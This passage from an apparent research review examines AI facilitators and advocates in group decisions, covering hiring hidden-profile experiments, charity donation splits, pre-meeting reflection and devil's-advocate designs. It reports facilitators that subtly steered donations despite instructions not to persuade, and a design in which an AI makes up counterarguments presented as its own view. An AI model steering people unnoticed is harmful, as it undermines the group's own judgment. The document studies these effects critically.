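Changing one's answer because others disagree is sometimes right. A panelist who knows little about a candidate should listen to people who know more, and Agranov and colleagues found that people imitate better-informed neighbours too little. The models that Ko and colleagues tested also benefited from honest peers. GPT-4o's accuracy on the science and mathematics questions rose by 7 percentage points when it first read five honest answers.

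How much agreement should count depends on how accurate the others are and whether their errors are independent. Suppose a panelist who is right in 75% of such choices prefers Lee, while three AIs that are each right 70% of the time prefer Novak. If all the errors are independent, the odds that Novak is better are

(0.7 / 0.3)³ × (0.25 / 0.75) ≈ 4.2

or a probability of 81%, so the panelist should switch. If the AIs are copies that always give the same answer, they count as one voice. The odds are then (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.25 / 0.75) ≈ 0.78, a probability of 44%, and the panelist should stick with Lee. In both cases the panelist hears three AIs recommend Novak.

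People and models also use other cues to decide whom to follow. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models' answers can depend more on who is said to hold a belief (such as human experts, friends or other models) than on the information in it. Deferring to experts is reasonable if they really are experts, but anyone can attribute a claim to experts.

To tell justified deference from conformity, researchers have to record people's private answers before they hear from the group, use questions with known answers, and include groups that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) points out that if the peers are always wrong, a model that judges each claim on its merits looks the same as one that never changes its answer. For example, one person might switch 60% of the time when the others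 are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong, while another never switches. The second person would score higher in a study where the others are always wrong.

These switching rates don't show whether people judged the arguments or just followed the group. Someone who always follows a group that is right 90% of the time will do well without judging any argument, but the same habit would be harmful with a group that is right half the time. Researchers should therefore vary how reliable the other members are and whether they are copies of one model, tell participants, and see whether participants adjust how readily they follow the group. To separate the effect of agreement from that of the arguments, researchers could show some participants only the others' votes, some the same votes with arguments, and some all the arguments from a single speaker. Private answers afterwards would show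 whether participants had changed their minds or only gone along in public.

The survival task that Yan and colleagues used already includes an expert ranking and collects participants' private answers before and after the discussion. If the AIs argued for rankings that were sometimes better and sometimes worse than the participants' own, the task could show whether people follow a supportive AI only when it is right.

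## Guiding the discussion instead of arguing for a choice

The hiring panel could also use its AI as a facilitator, which guides the discussion without recommending anyone. A facilitator doesn't need to know which candidate is best, so the panel relies less on the AI's judgment than it would with an advocate. Groups may gain more from help with their discussion than from another opinion, since more accommodating models did somewhat better in Werewolf and a lone advocate didn't make people more accurate about scientific claims.

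### A facilitator that doesn't know the answer

Córdova and colleagues tested this with 138 groups of three, who had to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, rated "average", "good" or "exceptional". The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members saw the same four attributes, and each also saw two that nobody else did. The table shows how many "exceptional" ratings each member could see before the discussion.

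| Information | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four attributes everyone saw | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Everything member 1 saw | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Everything member 2 saw | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Everything member 3 saw | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ten attributes | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The members' facts favored three different candidates, and only member 1's favored the best one, A. Member 2 would see that A was better than B only after hearing about all three of A's exceptional ratings that the other members held. Each person received a $1.50 bonus if their whole group voted for A.

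Some groups had no AI. In others, each member had a private facilitator whose messages nobody else could see, and in the rest, the whole group shared one. Both kinds worked in the same way. A program checked the chat every 10 seconds, and when it found a new message, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave each of three possible interventions a score from 0 to 100 for how much it would help at that moment:

- A summary scored higher if people were discussing several attributes at once or asking what they had covered.
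- A nudge scored higher if someone had been silent for the last eight to ten messages or hadn't named a specific attribute.
- A devil's advocate message scored higher if everyone had agreed quickly without looking at alternatives.

If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of that type in fewer than 75 words. Otherwise it posted nothing. If somebody posted while GPT-5 was scoring or writing, the program dropped the intervention and started again with the updated chat.

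GPT-5 didn't know any ratings until members mentioned them. But the shared facilitator knew which attributes each member had ratings for (mentorship and teaching for member 1, for example), so it could ask the right person for a missing rating. In a real meeting, a facilitator would often have to find out who knows what.

The devil's advocate messages also came close to advocacy, because GPT-5 was instructed to name a rival to the group's favourite and give strong reasons to choose that rival. But the rival depended on whom the group favoured at the time and was not fixed in advance.

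### More right answers and more agreement

Without an AI, 15 of 46 groups voted unanimously for A, compared with 26 of 46 with either type of facilitator. The 95% confidence interval for this 24-point difference is about 7 to 41 points, so the benefit is probably real but could be fairly small.

A group succeeded only if its members agreed and were right. The table separates agreement from correctness, using counts derived from the odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimous votes.

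| Condition | All chose A | All chose the same wrong candidate | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private facilitators | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Shared facilitator | 26 | 12 | 8 |

Half of the groups without an AI agreed unanimously, compared with about 80% of those with one. Among the groups that agreed, 65% were right without an AI, 70% with private facilitators and 68% with a shared one. If 65% had also been right with an AI, 24 or 25 groups in each AI condition would have been right instead of 26, so nearly all of the gain came from more groups agreeing.

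The extra agreement was still useful. Compared with the groups that had no AI, each AI condition had 11 more groups that agreed on the best candidate and only three or four more that agreed on a wrong one. If the facilitators had pushed divided groups to pick a candidate at random, about a third of the extra agreements would have been right. But 25% of all groups with an AI agreed on a wrong candidate, compared with 17% of those without. This difference could easily be due to chance, but an employer still shouldn't trust a unanimous vote more because an AI led the discussion.

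The measure also counts a 2–1 vote for A as a failure, although a panel that decides by majority would have hired the right person. Córdova and colleagues don't report how the divided groups split. If most of the 23 divided groups without an AI had two votes for A, a facilitator would have helped panels that decide by majority very little, or even harmed them.

### Did the groups share more of what they knew?

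Groups without an AI mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about A. The average was 1.9 with private facilitators and 2.3 with a shared one, and only the shared facilitator's increase over groups without an AI was statistically significant. But for the same number of messages and facts discussed, groups with private facilitators repeated public facts, which everyone already knew, about half as often as groups without an AI.

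Sharing more facts can't explain the whole improvement, at least with private facilitators. For each group, the researchers worked out how many members could tell that A was ahead from their own facts and those mentioned in the chat. At least two members could tell in 18 groups without an AI, 13 with private facilitators and 23 with a shared facilitator. The groups with private facilitators were less well informed than those without an AI, yet 11 more of them were right.

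In 15 of the 26 groups that chose A with private facilitators, at most one member had facts that put A ahead. Some of these groups may have just followed member 1, who had reason to favour A from the start. If so, persuasion still contributed to their choice, and member 2 could have been just as convincing about B. Córdova and colleagues suggest instead that a private facilitator may repeat facts that go against a member's first preference, which people tend to discount. The groups weren't randomly assigned to share more or fewer facts, so these comparisons can't show which explanation is right.

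The experiment also tested the three interventions together, so it isn't clear which kind of message helped, or whether a simple summary would have been enough. Nearly everyone saw a summary, while 56% of people with private facilitators and 76% of those with a shared one saw a devil's advocate message.

### When everyone starts out wrong

Alsobay and colleagues got a less encouraging result from the task about Eldoron and Myloria. They instructed their facilitator, GPT-4o, to make sure everyone spoke and to track each city's pros and cons. It wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. Groups with this facilitator shared more information, mainly because their least active members took part more. But they didn't choose the best city significantly more often than groups without a facilitator. Neither did groups with a human facilitator, who was an ordinary participant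 rather than a professional.

The task was harder because every member's own facts favoured Myloria. Someone whose facts gave Myloria a score of 3 and Eldoron a score of 1 needed to hear three more good facts about Eldoron to prefer it, unless bad facts about Myloria also came out. A group could therefore share much more information and still choose the wrong city. In the hiring task, somebody usually had reason to support the best candidate from the start, and the disagreement gave members a reason to compare what they knew.

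Córdova and colleagues also used a newer model and smaller groups than Alsobay and colleagues, who paid everyone a flat fee rather than offering a bonus for the right choice as Córdova and colleagues did. Córdova and colleagues think their facilitator may have worked better because it chose when to speak and addressed specific problems, including early agreement. This is plausible, but nobody has tested both facilitators on the same task.

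### How a facilitator can steer without recommending anything

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied how groups divide donations among charities, a decision with no right answer. Their two experiments involved 879 participants in groups of three and a total of $7,200 in real donations. In each of three rounds, the members separately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it for five minutes and then divided it again. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence over where the money went.

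The first experiment, with 204 participants, compared three models that had only brief instructions to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 participants, compared no facilitator with two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarised the discussion, and the other looked for problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and tried to correct them.

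Neither version increased agreement significantly more than discussion without an AI. On a scale with a maximum of 100, average agreement rose by 7.1 points without an AI, by 8.5 with the summarising version and by 7.1 with the version that looked for problems. But there was little room to improve, because without an AI the average score after discussion was already 95.9, and at least half of the discussions ended at 100. All members had also read the same descriptions of the charities, so a facilitator had no hidden facts to draw out.

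The results may differ from those of the hiring task partly because the two tasks measure agreement differently. A vote among three candidates is either unanimous or not, whereas two people who give a charity 30% and 35% count as almost in agreement.

Yet the facilitators changed where some of the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less with the summarising version than without an AI, and 5.5 points less with the version that looked for problems. The researchers had not planned to look for such shifts, and checking nine charities gave them many chances to find one by luck. However, they report p-values below 0.001 for these results, which is low enough to allow for that many comparisons.

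Nobody had told the AI to disfavour this charity. The summarising version had instructions not to suggest amounts, and the other not to lead or persuade. Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the facilitators often repeated a split one member had proposed, which made an unusual proposal more prominent and perhaps more legitimate.

In one group from the first experiment, a participant had given 40% each to two animal charities and 20% to a charity for orphans. A second had divided everything between the animal charities but was willing to change. Gemini repeated both splits and asked whether the group wanted to leave the orphans out. The first participant then said that giving 50% to each animal charity would be fine too, and Gemini proposed this to the group. It also asked whether anyone wanted to keep a small share for the orphans, but the first participant accepted the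 proposal without one. All three participants had favoured animals from the start, so they might have agreed on this split anyway. But Gemini had turned a tentative suggestion into the option that everyone else had to respond to.

A little extra influence can produce a shift of this size. Suppose three people want to give a charity 40%, 30% and 5% of the money. If they have equal influence, they settle on the average, 25%. If a facilitator repeats the lowest figure until it gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, they settle on 20%. People who don't account for repetition could make this change without learning anything new.

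Even an accurate summary can steer a group. In the hiring task, the AI's summaries counted the exceptional ratings mentioned so far. On the four attributes that everyone saw, C had two exceptional ratings, while A and B had one each. If the group had discussed only those attributes, a summary would have shown C in the lead, although A was the best candidate. Researchers could check for this effect by comparing how often groups chose B and C with and without an AI.

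To test whether the AI steers the group by repeating a proposal, researchers could randomly choose which member's proposal it mentions first or most often. If the group's decision moved toward that proposal, the AI could avoid this steering by presenting all proposals together or by asking for everyone's figures before repeating any.

### Liking a facilitator is not the same as benefiting from it

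Parisi and colleagues report that participants preferred discussions with an AI. This preference may be weaker than it sounds, because two of the three conditions in the second experiment included an AI, so participants choosing at random would have picked an AI condition two-thirds of the time. Ratings given just after each discussion were nearly the same in all three conditions. For example, participants' ratings of how heard they felt averaged 4.5 out of 5 without an AI and 4.4 with either version of the AI.

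Many of those who preferred the AI said it had included everyone, but the transcripts don't support this. The number of messages varied among group members about as much with an AI as without one, and people wrote slightly fewer messages with it (14 per discussion instead of 15). People may still have felt more included because the AI acknowledged what they said, which message counts don't measure.

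Participants in the hiring experiment also rated the shared facilitator higher than the private ones on all eight questions, seven of them significantly. But the same number of groups chose the best candidate in both conditions. A company that picks a facilitator on user ratings alone could choose one that people enjoy but doesn't improve their decisions, or one that shifts their decisions without anyone noticing.

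### Asking questions before the meeting

An AI can also help people prepare individually, then leave them to talk among themselves. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

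Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes chatting with Gemma 4, an open model from Google. It prompted them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider why someone might disagree. It was instructed to stay neutral and not press anyone to change their mind. Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

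A language model then scored the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their views, how much they respected other people's arguments, and how hard they tried to find common ground. Groups that had talked to the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control group, so about 62% of them scored above the typical control group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups whose members had written answers alone. Writing alone made no detectable difference compared with the video.

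The improvement came from the 303 groups whose members began on opposing sides, where the difference between the AI and the video was 0.38 standard deviations. The researchers found no improvement in the other 88 groups, perhaps because people who agree have less need to justify themselves or answer objections.

Talking to the AI also led people to revise their opinions earlier. During the preparation, 30% of those who talked to it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. But by the end of the group discussion, opinions had moved by about the same total amount in all three conditions, and in the same direction on average. This is some evidence that the AI didn't steer people toward one side, although it could have pushed different people in opposite directions.

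Gemma 4 both asked the questions and scored the discussions. If people picked up phrases or habits of argument from chatting with it, their discussions might have scored higher because they sounded like the model. Li and colleagues judged the scores reliable after comparing them with those of another Google model and having people check 108 messages. A blind comparison of all the discussions by human raters would be more convincing.

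The score also doesn't measure whether a group decides well. A panelist can give careful reasons for choosing Novak, respect every objection and still be wrong. To find out whether reflection improves decisions, researchers could have people answer the AI's questions before a task with a right answer. In a hidden profile, asking people what they know that others might not would be especially useful, because it could remind them to mention it.

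### A devil's advocate for the person who disagrees

A panelist may have an important objection but be afraid to raise it in front of their boss. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) described an AI that lets such a person object anonymously. The person sends the AI a private message, which it rewrites and posts to the group as its own view. If nobody has sent it an objection, it makes up a counterargument, so the others can't tell which of its messages came from a person. It posts after about every eight messages from the group. The paper reported no experiment.

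*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in groups of three seniors and one junior. An AI that raised its own counterarguments made people, especially the juniors, more satisfied with the discussion and its result.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested both functions on 96 people in South Korea. They worked in 24 groups, each with three seniors and one junior, and made decisions such as whom to promote to team leader. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a riskier one. The seniors also decided whether the junior would get a bonus, so the junior risked losing it by disagreeing. Each group made one decision without an AI and another with one. In some groups the AI raised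 only its own counterarguments, and in others it also passed on the junior's private messages.

*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that counterarguments from an AI made the atmosphere more open and juniors more satisfied. When the AI also passed on juniors' private messages anonymously, juniors took part more but felt less safe to speak up and were less satisfied. Anonymity protected the juniors, but according to the paper, seniors discounted messages they thought came from a machine, so juniors saw their own arguments ignored.

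These results are tentative. Each version of the AI was tested with only 12 groups, each with one junior. The earlier experiment also had 12 groups of the same composition, so the two papers may share some data. The contrarian AIs that Yan and colleagues tested made people feel less safe to speak up, whereas a counterarguing AI had the opposite effect here. The difference may come from style, since this AI acknowledged the other view first and mostly asked questions. A counterarguing AI may also be more welcome to someone who already disagrees with everyone else.

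The experiment doesn't show that the AI improved any decision. Overall, groups chose the option the seniors preferred about 80% of the time, and neither option was objectively right. If the junior's risky option had been a bad one, helping the junior win would have hurt the group. Testing whether an AI like this improves decisions would require tasks where the junior is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

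### Comparing a facilitator with an advocate

No published experiment appears to compare a facilitator with an equally capable advocate on the same task. Comparing existing studies can't show which role works better, because they use different models, questions and measures of success. When a facilitator helps with a hidden-profile task and an advocate fails to help people judge scientific claims, the difference in results could come from the tasks rather than the roles.

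A direct comparison could use the hiring task, with the same model serving as advocate in some groups and facilitator in others. The AI would receive some of the private facts, as if it were a fourth member. As an advocate, it would argue for the candidate it thought best. As a facilitator, it would share its facts but otherwise only summarise and ask questions. A third set of groups would get the same facts in writing, without an AI. The researchers would also vary whether the AI's facts pointed to the best candidate. An advocate would probably help the group when they did and harm it otherwise, while a facilitator's effect should depend less on which facts it had.

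The same experiment could test a more persuasive and a less persuasive model in each role. A more persuasive facilitator might get quiet members to share more, but people might also rely more on its summaries. If those summaries accidentally favoured a candidate, it would steer the group towards that candidate more strongly than a less persuasive facilitator would.
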